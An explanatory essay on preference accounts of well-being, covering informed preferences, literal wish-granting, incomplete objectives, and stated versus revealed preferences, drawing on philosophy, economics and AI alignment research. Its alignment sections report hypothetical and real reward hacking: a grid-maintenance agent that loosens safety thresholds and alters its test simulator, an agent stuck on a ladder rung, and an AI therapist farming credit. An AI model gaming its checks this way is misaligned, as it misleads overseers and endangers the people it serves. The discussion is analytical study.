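# Judging what is good for someone from what they want: preference accounts, idealised preferences and how they fail in practice

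## What preference accounts say is good for a person

According to preference accounts of well-being, a person's life goes well for her to the extent that she gets what she wants, or what she would want if she were better informed. Philosophers and economists developed most of the theory in the twentieth century, and it remains one of the leading views in both fields. It appeals to anyone who has to act on someone else's behalf, because it makes that person's own wants the measure of success.

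Getting what one wants can turn out badly. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), the economist John Harsanyi described a man called Ron who has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A would be the best treatment. Ron wrongly believes that B is better, but B is quite ineffective against his type of pneumonia. If Ron asks for B and his doctor prescribes it, he gets what he asked for and is worse off than he would have been with A.

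Ron's doctor is a prescriber in the ordinary sense. More broadly, a prescriber is anyone who recommends a goal to another person or pursues one for her, such as a friend, an official or a product designer. A prescriber has to find a goal that is good for the other person, working largely from what she wants, even though what she asks for, what she wants and what is good for her may all differ.

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good for a person in itself. A medicine is merely useful to a patient, since its value lies in the health it brings. Well-being is also distinct from moral goodness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, a gift to charity may be morally good, but whether giving it was good for the giver is still an open question.

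Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. Objective-list theorists hold that goods such as knowledge and friendship benefit a person whether or not she wants them. Preference theorists hold that friendship is good for someone because she wants it and has it. The three theories agree about most lives, since nearly everyone both wants friends and enjoys having them. They disagree about why friendship is good, and about whether it is good for the unusual person who has no interest in it.

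*Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2016) sets out the standard view, on which a desire is fulfilled if and only if the desired thing occurs, even if the person never learns of it. Suppose a novelist wants her book to find readers, and it finds thousands in a country whose sales reports never reach her. Her desire is fulfilled. If the book finds no readers and her agent invents sales figures to cheer her up, she feels satisfied but her desire is unfulfilled. Similarly, someone who wants to write a great novel does not get her wish by hallucinating that she has written one in the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies a lifetime of convincing illusions. A prescriber therefore cannot treat a client's contentment as proof that a preference has been fulfilled. Most desire theorists also hold that the stronger a desire is, the more its fulfilment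 benefits the person and the more its frustration harms them.

### Actual, informed and ideal preferences

Preference theorists disagree about whether the doctor should be guided by what Ron wants now or by what he would want if he knew more. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) distinguishes three versions of the theory. The actual version counts the preferences a person has when she chooses. The informed version counts the preferences she can form from accurate information and considered judgement about her options and circumstances. The ideal version counts the preferences she would have with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning. Many philosophers refine the theory by imagining an ideal adviser, a better-informed self who is asked what the actual person should want.

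The informed and ideal versions both require a person's preferences to be informed and consistent. The usual example of consistency is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If she instead prefers C to A, she may pay a little for each swap and end up with the option she started with and less money. The ideal version requires full information and consistency. The informed version allows gaps in information and some inconsistency, and Fumagalli lets the standard vary with the person and the choice. Choosing an operation, for example, presumably requires more information than choosing lunch.

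Authors use these labels differently. Harsanyi uses "informed preference" for the preference Ron would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Fumagalli calls this an ideal preference and uses "informed" in a more modest sense, which is easier to work with because no patient knows everything relevant.

The actual version is less naive than Ron's case suggests. Ron wants B only as a means of getting well, so a defender of actual preferences can reply that B frustrates the desire that matters, which is to get well. Heathwood considers a harder case, in which someone longs for a slice of cherry pie for its own sake, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Heathwood answers that eating the pie is good for him in itself but bad for him overall, because the reaction will frustrate many of his other desires, such as to avoid feeling sick and to go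 on a hike. This answer doesn't require guessing what he would want if he knew more, but it works only if he has enough other desires that the illness would frustrate.

The economist Robert Sugden and others object to the informed version because they doubt that people have a consistent, well-informed set of preferences beneath their mistakes for an expert to uncover. Fumagalli replies that the theory does not depend on such an inner rational agent, because its conditions apply to preferences and not to the psychological process that produced them. He points to a method devised by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who count one option as better for a person only if she never chooses the other when the first is available. If her choice changes with some irrelevant feature of the situation, such as the wording of a form, they leave the question open, unless one of the choices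 rests on a demonstrable mistake about the options. Bernheim concedes that the method may settle little where inconsistency is widespread. A prescriber who adopts it must accept that the client's preferences will sometimes not decide the matter.

### Preferences as well-being and preferences as evidence

On all three versions, getting what one wants is itself what makes a life go better. Philosophers call this the constitutive reading. One can rely heavily on preferences without accepting it. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) deny that welfare is preference satisfaction, because people often want things for reasons other than self-interest, and because false beliefs can lead even a self-interested person to prefer what is worse for her. They keep a weaker claim, the evidential reading, which holds that people's preferences reliably indicate what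 is good for them when they are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve those interests.

The choice between the readings changes what a prescriber can get wrong. If satisfying preferences constitutes well-being, then whatever the client prefers is good for the client, provided the preference meets the theory's conditions. The prescriber can still misread the preference or choose a poor way to satisfy it. If preferences are evidence of what is good for the client, she must also ask how good a judge the client is on the subject, and other evidence may outweigh the client's view. Ron, for example, is a poor judge of antibiotics but may be an excellent judge of whether he would put up with a week of nausea to get back to work sooner, and on that question his doctor has little reason to look past his preference.

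Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, extends the case against the constitutive reading to preferences that are both informed and rational. Fumagalli defends that reading partly by observing that satisfying well-informed, consistent preferences tends to bring people more of what matters to their welfare than satisfying confused ones. This is probably true, but it does not favour his side, because anyone who treats preferences as evidence of welfare would also expect better-informed preferences to be better evidence. The evidential reading has a gap too, because its defenders want to stay neutral about what well-being is, and it is hard to check how reliably preferences indicate well-being without some independent idea of it.

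### The case for the view

The best-known argument for tying a person's good to her wants comes from the philosopher Peter Railton. He wrote in 1986 that what is valuable in itself for a person must connect with something he would find attractive, at least if he were rational and aware. Any other view would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* starts from this passage and illustrates the idea with Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative and whose religion only shames her. It would be absurd to tell Ann that all three are nevertheless good for her in themselves.

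The argument gives preference accounts less support than it first seems to, though few people would disagree about Ann. Fanciullo argues that Railton's thought, properly stated, requires only that having a good involve some positive feeling on the person's part. If someone places no value on friendship but has had much joy and affection from his friends, calling those friendships good for him is not alienating in the way it would be for Ann. Hedonists and objective-list theorists can also call them good for him. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, likewise argues that sophisticated objectivists can accept a requirement that a person's good resonate with her. Königs (2022), in *Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?*, goes further, arguing that nobody has satisfactorily stated the requirement in a form that supports theories based on a person's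 attitudes. Railton's requirement rules out prescribing without regard to how the client responds, but it does not establish that her wants alone decide what is good for her.

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi defended preference autonomy, the principle that in deciding what is good or bad for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He accepted that people sometimes want things that are bad for them, but thought this could only mean that what a person is now trying to achieve conflicts with his preferences at some deeper level. He distinguished manifest preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on error, careless reasoning or passing emotion, from true preferences, which the person would have if he knew all the facts, reasoned with the greatest care and was calm.

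The principle forbids prescribers to judge a client's life by their own ideals. But it can be abused, because a prescriber who overrides what the client says can always claim to be serving the client's true preferences, and the client cannot easily prove otherwise. Harsanyi also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice when adding up the good of society. That exclusion concerns what other people owe a malicious person, and it leaves open whether getting his way would be good for him.

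Heathwood reports another argument, based on reasons for action. If a person has reason to do only what satisfies her desires, and she always has some reason to do what is in her own interest, then her interest must lie in satisfying her desires. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is at least as controversial as the conclusion.

Economists also had practical motives. Choices are easier to observe than happiness, which is private and hard to measure. According to Harsanyi, economists turned to preferences partly for that reason and partly to escape an outdated psychology in which people act only for pleasure. Preferences also suited decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. In a founding paper of 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey stipulated that "goods" would mean the things a person ultimately desires. Economists could use preferences to rank a person's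 options, represent the ranking by a utility function and put a money value on the results. These advantages explain why the theory spread, but they don't show that satisfying preferences is what makes life good.

According to an objection that goes back to Aristotle, the theory has the order of explanation backwards. People want to write a great novel because they think it worth writing, not the other way round. This is a serious difficulty for the constitutive reading. It somewhat favours the evidential reading, because a want that follows from a judgement about what is good could be evidence of what is good.

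### From Hobbes to the welfare economists

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that each man calls good whatever he desires. Sidgwick quoted the line in *Methods of Ethics* and raised the case of a man who drinks champagne knowing it will disagree with him. He explained that the drinker foresees the bad effects but does not feel them in advance, so they do not weaken his desire as they should. What a person desires at any moment is therefore only an apparent good. Sidgwick proposed looking instead at what she would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what attaining it would be like.

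Sidgwick thought a person's good on the whole must also take account of the consequences of her choices, and some choices change a person's desires so thoroughly that she never regrets them. He thought it worse for someone to live out his days as a contented pig when he might have been something more. He therefore required that a person foresee and vividly imagine all the consequences of every course open to her now, before the choice has changed her. He found this definition intelligible but elaborate, and preferred to define a person's good as what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason. John Rawls took up the earlier definition, based on foresight, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where a person's good depends on the plan of life she would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts.

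Economists came to preference accounts differently. In 1920, Arthur Pigou still held that welfare consists of states of consciousness, and he used desires, measured in money, as indirect evidence of them. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. Hausman and McPherson's proposal would make preferences evidence of welfare again, roughly as they were for Pigou.

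### Stated, revealed and reflectively endorsed preferences

Whichever version is right, a prescriber has to find out what someone wants, and there is more than one way to tell. A stated preference is what a person says she wants. A revealed preference is what her choices suggest she wants. A reflectively endorsed preference is one she still stands by after considering the relevant facts, her other aims and how she came to have it.

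Suppose a woman tells a nurse that she wants to give up smoking, which is her stated preference. She buys a packet every morning, which reveals a preference for carrying on. Some weeks later she thinks carefully about the state of her lungs, her hope of running a race with her daughter, and the fact that she took up smoking to get along with colleagues she no longer sees. Her reflectively endorsed preference, the one she stands by after thinking it over, is to smoke one cigarette on Saturdays with an old friend and none in between.

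Harsanyi discusses a starker version of the case, in which a drug addict decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug but keeps giving in to the urge. Harsanyi accepts this decision as the man's real preference if there is some sign that he is serious, such as a willingness to seek medical help. He would accept the opposite decision on the same terms, so the considered preference need not match what a doctor would advise. It may also differ from what the person would want if he knew everything, which nobody can observe. The woman can tell the nurse what she concluded after reflection, and in practice that is often as close to an ideal preference as a prescriber will get.

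The nurse, like any prescriber, works in a particular order. She starts with the woman's request and looks for the aim behind it, which may be to improve her health or only to stop being asked about cigarettes. Then she finds out what the woman wants, from her words, her choices and her second thoughts, and decides which of those wants bear on the woman's own good. She corrects for what the woman does not know and for any pressure that has shaped her wants. Next, she considers what the woman is likely to want later, which may differ from what she wants today. Before recommending anything, the nurse predicts what pursuing the goal would do. She can decide whether to follow, question or refuse the request only after these steps.

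## From the request to the aim behind it

People who ask for something usually say much less than they mean. If a woman asks a recruiter to find her the best-paid job he can, she expects him to know that she would rather not work nights on an oil rig. Fulfilling a request literally means bringing about exactly what the words describe and ignoring everything else. This can harm the person who asked. She may have named a means to what she wants instead of the end itself. She may have left out things she took for granted, or a condition on which the request depended. Or she may have named a measure that can rise while the thing she hoped it would measure gets worse.

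### How a literal reading goes wrong

Heathwood describes a woman who wants it to snow in the mountains, but only so that the skiing will be good on her coming trip. It snows, but she has had to cancel the trip, so getting the snow she wanted does her no good. Her desire for snow is instrumental because she wants it only as a means to something else. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, as her desire to ski may be. The usual response to such cases is that only the fulfilment of intrinsic desires is good for a person in itself.

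Most theorists accept this restriction without argument, but Heathwood is not sure they should. Suppose a father wants his son to get As, and the son does. This seems good for the father, yet he may want the As only as a means, perhaps to a university place. A defender of the restriction can reply that the father also wants his son to do well for its own sake, and that good marks are part of doing well. That is probably true of most fathers, but a theorist who gives this reply whenever an instrumental desire looks important will soon have no desires left to exclude. A prescriber can get by with a simpler test, asking whether the client would still want the thing if its purpose no longer applied. The skier would stop caring about snow, but the father might well be pleased with the As even if his son had decided against university.

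The same choice can come from either kind of desire. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it would do better to find her a healthier ice cream.

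Omissions are harder to notice, because people don't mention what seems obvious. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and starved because his food turned to gold too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, call his wish an incomplete representation of what he wanted. In a more everyday example, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, asked language models whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models recommended walking, although the car has to be there too.

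A request can also be complete when someone makes it and go wrong later. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described a bottle factory owner who programs his factory for maximum productivity and might be bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The owner wanted bottles only if people would buy them, which they did when he gave the order. A prescriber who understood a request perfectly at first may therefore need to ask about it again months later.

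Measures cause trouble when someone can improve the number without improving what it stands for. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe an imaginary coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its designers reward it for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. To keep passing the tests, it alters the simulator. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Similarly, a dieter who judges his health by his weight can improve the number by losing muscle.

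### Wishes granted by something powerful

Folklore has many stories in which wishes are granted literally, and writers on machines have borrowed them. Wiener retold "The Monkey's Paw", a tale by W. W. Jacobs in which a man acquires a talisman that grants wishes. He wishes for £200. Soon afterwards an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as a consolation. The father then wishes his son back, and a ghost knocks at the door. He uses his last wish to send it away.

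Wiener expected similar results wherever people give a machine a purpose and cannot effectively interrupt it. He wrote that they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Much of his worry was about speed. The sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to carrying water and cannot make it stop, and he would have drowned if he had needed to look up the right spell in his master's books first. By the same reasoning, an incomplete request to a slow helper is less dangerous, because the person who made it has time to notice the mistake.

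In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until an outcome its user has specified occurs. The user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is inside. The pump does not understand English, so he identifies her with a photograph and tells the pump to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

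Each correction rules out one bad route and leaves countless others open. Yudkowsky argues that a request sounds much safer to the speaker than it is because he never considers the plans he would find appalling. He concludes that no wish is safe if it is "smaller than an entire human morality". This is persuasive for a device that will take any physically possible route, but less so for a neighbour, who would think of only a few ways to get an old woman out of a house and would dislike most of the bad ones as much as her son does.

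In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) call a similar helper the Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly what its master orders. In one version of the folklore, the golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. Muehlhauser and Helm suppose that the genie will enforce throughout the universe whatever moral principles someone gives it. They expect bad results from two of its properties: superpower, which lets it reach its goals by efficient methods that nobody foresaw, and literalness, which means it responds only to precise specifications and has no common sense to fill the gaps.

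One of their examples concerns preference accounts directly. Suppose someone orders a machine with the genie's powers to satisfy human desires as fully as possible. People's desires are often inconsistent, and one person's may conflict with another's. The machine could therefore satisfy desires more fully by rewiring everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground than by building a world to suit the desires they have. "Give people what they want" is thus an incomplete request too, since whoever makes it presumably assumes the helper will not choose what people want.

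### Why a wider search can do more harm

Even without magic, more power to fulfil an incomplete request can make the result worse. Suppose the woman looking for work asks only for the best-paid job, but what is good for her is pay plus rest. We can score pay and rest relative to her present job, so a negative score for rest means she would be more tired than she is now. The recruiter's first search finds jobs A and B, and a wider search adds C.

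| Job | Pay | Rest | Total good for her |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| C | 14 | −6 | 8 |

After the first search, a recruiter who looks only at pay chooses B, which is also the better job for her, so neither of them has reason to suspect that the request was incomplete. After the wider search, he chooses C, the worst of the three.

If the recruiter had gone by the total, the wider search could not have hurt her, because he could always have fallen back on B. Going by pay alone, he may pass over B for a better-paid job that is worse for her overall. A wider search might have found a job that was excellent in both respects. But employers often pay unusually well because the work demands something unusual, so a search for the highest salary tends to find jobs that are bad in ways the client didn't mention. An incomplete request therefore becomes more dangerous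 as the search becomes more powerful, and good results from small searches are weak evidence that a large one will go well.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general result of this kind. In their model, a person cares about *L* features of the world and gives a robot an objective that covers only some of them. More of any feature is better for her, but resources are limited, so at some point the robot can increase one feature only by reducing another. The robot keeps increasing the value of its objective for as long as it can.

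Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and value the sum of the four. The squares of the four quantities can add up to no more than 100. An even split gives 5 of each and a total of 20. If the system puts everything into revenue and engagement, it gets about 7.1 of each and a total of about 14. In their simulation, the designers gain at first, then the gains level off, and finally the designers lose. The same happens whichever two of the four quantities are in the objective.

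The main theorem is that, under certain conditions, a robot with a fixed objective that omits at least one feature will, if it optimises for long enough, push the person's welfare below any given level. One condition is, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this, as when each extra hour of rest matters less than the one before. Another condition is that some omitted feature can fall far enough to outweigh everything gained. The theorem also assumes that the robot never stops of its own accord and that nobody revises its objective. Few human helpers are like that. For example, a recruiter stops when he has filled the post, and his client can turn the job down.

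Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every unmentioned feature as it found it, so that improving the stated objective also improves the person's situation. This is hard to arrange when the unmentioned features are numerous and unknown. The second is for the person to keep revising the objective to cover whatever matters most to her at the time. This works if the robot changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up and doesn't destroy things for no gain. In their model, combining the two remedies leads to the best attainable result.

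*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* reaches a related conclusion by asking how much a designer would have to tell an AI system about their preferences to make a fixed objective safe. That amount grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by roughly the number of safe alternatives the system needs in case its first choice can't be achieved. Marklund and colleagues argue that for a capable system in a complicated world, the total is impossibly large. In their model, the danger comes from competence, because random or simple behaviour is harmless. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: with suitable limits on the system's capabilities, even an objective that conveys very little about the designer's preferences can do some good. The first job search, which found only A and B, was limited in this way.

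The basic theorem makes the strong assumption that learning how much someone likes one outcome reveals nothing about how much she would like another. Real preferences are more orderly than that. For example, a client who hates a 70-hour week will also hate a 71-hour one. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that the person values equally, but they still treat the groups as independent of one another, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to ordinary preferences.

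### Rewarding the means

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows that a small mistake about what someone wants for its own sake can ruin the result. Its model has three states. In the common state nothing good or bad happens, and a helper usually waits there a long time. The helper then passes through the means, where it loses 1 point, and reaches the end, where it earns a large reward. After that it returns to the common state.

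Suppose the reward is 100 points and the average wait is 100 steps. A full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 99 points, or nearly 1 point a step. Suppose also that the helper's scoring rule mistakenly awards 5 points for each step at the means. Under that rule, completing cycles earns about 1 point a step, while staying at the means forever earns 5 points a step. A helper that maximises its score will therefore stay there, and the person will lose 1 point at every step, which is the worst result the model allows.

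Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make such mistakes harmful. The end must be very rewarding but impossible to reach often. There must also be a means that leads to great benefits and is easy for the helper to return to or stay at, but is much worse than average in itself. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a more general version to later work. But they point to a real case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder to fetch a key. An agent trained on human feedback went to the top rung and stayed there.

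In a hypothetical case closer to a prescriber's work, an AI therapist treats patients who wash their hands compulsively, and it earns credit whenever a patient delays washing for a minute. Each delay is a step towards a cure, but a cured patient leaves and brings no more credit. The therapist could therefore score best by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

Such scoring rules can arise without anyone writing them down. One common way of training AI systems infers what people value from their choices, assuming they choose whatever is most rewarding in itself. But people also choose with later benefits in mind, as Alice may have done with the vegetables. Marklund and colleagues prove that in one simple set-up the standard method wrongly counts all of this anticipated benefit as immediate reward. A human assistant who only watched what Alice ate could make the same mistake, though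 he could also ask her.

### What a competent helper can infer

Most helpers, unlike the genies in wish stories, don't take requests literally. A competent recruiter would look at the hours for job C and phone his client before accepting it, because he would take "best-paid" to mean "best-paid among the jobs I could stand". On this view, the wish stories describe a fault of crude machines, which can be fixed by building helpers that infer intent from context. Language models let us test this view, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can draw on the same shared background as a human listener.

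Language models are often very good at working out what people mean. *FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, 2026) tested whether models could tell which situation the same verb evoked in different contexts, in English and Japanese. Several large models scored higher than the human reference group. *AURA* (2026) used 100 questions whose literal wording hid the user's real need. Literal answers covered 22% of the hidden needs, and a system that first inferred the user's intent covered 80%. A similar system without the inference step reached 73%, so most of the improvement did not depend on that step. The experiment used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

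Models do less well when they have to act on a requirement that nobody has stated. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models 205 tasks that looked simple but involved unstated needs, such as privacy or accessibility, which the models could discover by exploring. The best model passed 48.3% of them. *The Model Says Walk* gives a reason to distrust some of the higher scores in this area. It compared pairs of questions that differed only in whether a hidden constraint applied. A model that always favours the cautious answer will seem to have noticed the constraint when it applies, but will give the same answer when it does not. Ordinary accuracy scores overstated how well all ten models in the study did. Some models missed constraints like the one at the car wash and applied nonexistent ones elsewhere.

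Models often have more trouble acting on an inference about what a user wants than making it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that researchers could tell from the internal activity of six models whether a user wanted recognition or an evaluation, even when the user had not said. Their accuracy was between 0.87 and 0.95, against 0.65 for a method that used only the words. The models acted on users' intent less reliably than they represented it, although the evidence for this was weaker where the intent was unstated. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found a similar gap with ambiguous questions. Models often recognised the ambiguity when asked to look, but in ordinary use they overwhelmingly answered without checking what the user meant.

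Models also differ greatly in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models, all since superseded, on office tasks with missing information and let them question the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Asking more is not always better. In *LHAW* (2026), 38% of the GPT-5.2 trials that included questions had unnecessary ones, and the most common fault across models was packing several questions into one. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that simply instructing models to clarify made them either ask every time or ask too vaguely to learn anything. They propose training a model with two rewards, one for asking only when the request is ambiguous and one for questions whose answers make the correct response more likely.

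These results weaken the view that machines can only take requests literally. They also show that a helper can understand an unstated requirement without giving it enough weight. People do this too. A recruiter on commission may know that job C would exhaust his client but give this too little weight. Yudkowsky made a related point in a note he added to the essay on wishes in 2024. He explained that the essay is about how much there is to human values, and therefore how much an AI would have to care about, and that it does not claim an advanced AI would fail to understand those values.

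### When the request is clear and still bad for her

Even a helper who understands the client and does as she asks may harm her. Suppose the woman wants the best-paid job because she is determined to earn more than her brother. She has read the contract for job C, knows the hours and wants it anyway. The recruiter understands what she wants and why, but he still doesn't know whether the job would be good for her. She may be mistaken about what her life would be like in that job, and he can't correct that by understanding her request better.

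In other cases there may be no definite aim to find. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, whom Muehlhauser and Helm quote, wrote in 1984 that "our goals themselves are ambiguous" and warned against believing that people know what they want and only struggle to express it. The woman may not have decided how much rest she would give up for how much money. If so, a recruiter who states her true aim has partly made it up.

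Inference can also go too far. She may want the highest salary for two years to clear a debt, and be willing to be tired. A recruiter who assumes that everyone needs rest, and drops job C from the list without telling her, has replaced her aim with his own. He should at least tell her what he has assumed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts AI research agents' responses to incomplete requests into asking a question, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of having noticed the gap. Stating an assumption is often enough when a mistake would be easy to correct. When it would be hard to correct, the prescriber should ask first. Van Roy (2025) remarks in *Reward Learning* that Midas's story could have ended well if the genie had asked whether he was really sure, even about food.

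The recruiter should ask only a few questions, and the client has to be able to answer them. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies requests to software agents, warns that excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result. He might first ask what the money is for, and whether she would still want the highest salary if she could get that some other way. If she wants to buy a house near her sister, a cheaper house may serve her better than a harder job. He should then ask what she would not give up for more pay, and what in her present life she wants to keep. People struggle to list everything they take for granted, so it helps to show her an extreme case, such as job C, and ask what is wrong with it. He can also ask how she would know, a year from now, that the move had been a mistake even though the salary was as promised. Finally, he should ask what would change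 her mind, and when he should check with her again.

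## What people say, what they choose and what they endorse on reflection

The recruiter now has his client's answers and her CV. Both are evidence of what she wants, but either can mislead him. Suppose she says she wants more time to herself, but her CV shows that she has twice left a job with short hours for a better-paid one with long hours. She may care about money more than she likes to admit. Or both moves may have been mistakes, and she is telling him what she learned from them.

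Economists have traditionally relied on what people do and dismissed what they say they want. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) explain in *How are Preferences Revealed?* that this is because talk, unlike behaviour, usually has no real consequences. They agree that nobody should take self-reports at face value, but they think it would be strange to work out someone's interests without considering her own view of them. They add that people sometimes try to make an impression through what they do as well as what they say.

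### How statements mislead

People often have no preference ready when asked for one. If the recruiter asks his client how much pay she would give up for an extra hour of sleep, she has probably never thought of a figure and will have to make one up. Psychologists and economists call the result a constructed preference. The economist Douglas Bernheim, whom Fumagalli quotes, thinks people often weigh up the many aspects of their experience only when they have to choose.

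An answer constructed on the spot depends on what the person has in mind. Beshears and colleagues give the example of a woman who is going out to dinner. If someone asks how many courses she plans to eat, her answer might depend on whether she is trying on a wedding dress or looking at the dessert tray, and either answer could be sincere.

Answers can also depend on how happy or healthy the person already is. Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between being happy and being physically healthy. Happier people were more likely to choose the happy life, and healthier people the healthy one. People may best understand the value of what they already have, or they may be reluctant to give it up. Either way, what a client says about how much her health matters may partly reflect how healthy she is now.

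What people say they want also depends on who is listening. A client may tell a recruiter that she wants "a challenge" because applicants are supposed to want one, and tell her sister that she wants to be home by six. This distortion is hard to spot in a single interview, because people who say what others expect can be calm, consistent and sincere.

### How choices mislead

Retirement savings plans show that a choice can reveal little about what someone wants. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed the way employees joined their plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were members six months after starting work. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were. Taking these choices at face value would mean concluding that most employees did not want to join under the first system and that nearly all did under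 the second. Some employees meant to switch but kept putting it off. Others may have taken the default as advice.

One remedy is to remove the default. A firm that did this told new employees to say yes or no to the plan within 30 days, and about 95% did so, some after several reminders. The enrolment rate was higher than when employees had to sign up and lower than under automatic enrolment, but slightly closer to the automatic rate. This suggests that many people who never signed up would have liked to be members.

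An active choice can still rest on a false belief. In surveys, workers on average rated their own employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund, when they are actually riskier. A worker who puts all her savings into her employer's shares may therefore misunderstand the risk rather than want it. Marketing can have a similar effect. Funds that track the same index of American shares are nearly identical, yet some charge about ten times as much as others, and customers pay partly because of the brand.

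Complicated choices can lead people to avoid choosing at all. Participation in workplace savings plans was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds a plan offered. Two firms offered a ready-made combination of contribution and investments to employees who had not joined, while keeping all the other options open. Participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points.

People learn from experience when the results of their choices come back quickly. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes someone about a third less likely to pay the same fee the next month. For most new customers, then, the fees were not evidence that they valued the right to pay late. Beshears and colleagues therefore give more weight to the choices people settle into after long practice. But many of the choices people seek advice on, such as how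 much to save for old age, give them little chance to practise.

Some choices mislead us about what is good for a person because she has to make them herself. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* describes Norma, who would be happiest if someone else gave her all of a sum of money. If the decision is hers, she feels responsible for the outcome and splits the money equally. Letting her choose a third party who will reliably give her everything doesn't help, because she would feel responsible for that too. An observer who went by Norma's choices would wrongly conclude that an equal split was best for her, so he has to ask her what she would like to happen.

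### Plans and temptations

At one company, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of them said they would increase their contributions within two months, and almost none did. Beshears and colleagues use a simple model to show how someone can sincerely make such a plan and then not carry it out.

Suppose an effort costs 4 units and brings a benefit of 6 one period later. Suppose also that the person counts everything that is not immediate at half its value. When she considers the effort well in advance, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so she weighs a cost of 2 against a benefit of 3 and plans to go ahead:

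−½(4) + ½(6) = 1

When the day comes, the cost is immediate and counts in full, while the benefit still counts at half:

−4 + ½(6) = −1

She backs out, and will do so every time unless she can commit herself in advance. Her plans and her conduct reveal different preferences, and as Beshears and colleagues acknowledge, an observer cannot tell from her choices alone which to respect. To side with the plan, the observer has to make a further assumption, for example that a benefit matters just as much whenever it arrives.

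### Choosing what one expects to enjoy less

People also choose against their own forecasts of happiness when there is no obvious temptation. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. The researchers described pairs of options and asked people which they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. Most answered both questions; some answered only one.

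One pair of options consisted of two jobs. The first pays $80,000 a year and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep a night. The second pays $140,000, but its unusual hours allow only about 6. Of the patients who said both which job they would choose and which would make them happier, 87% gave the same answer to both questions. Another 12% thought they would be happier with more sleep but would choose the higher-paid job, while 1% thought they would be happier in the higher-paid job but would choose more sleep. Among students who expected one job to make them happier than the other, those last two figures were 23% and 1%.

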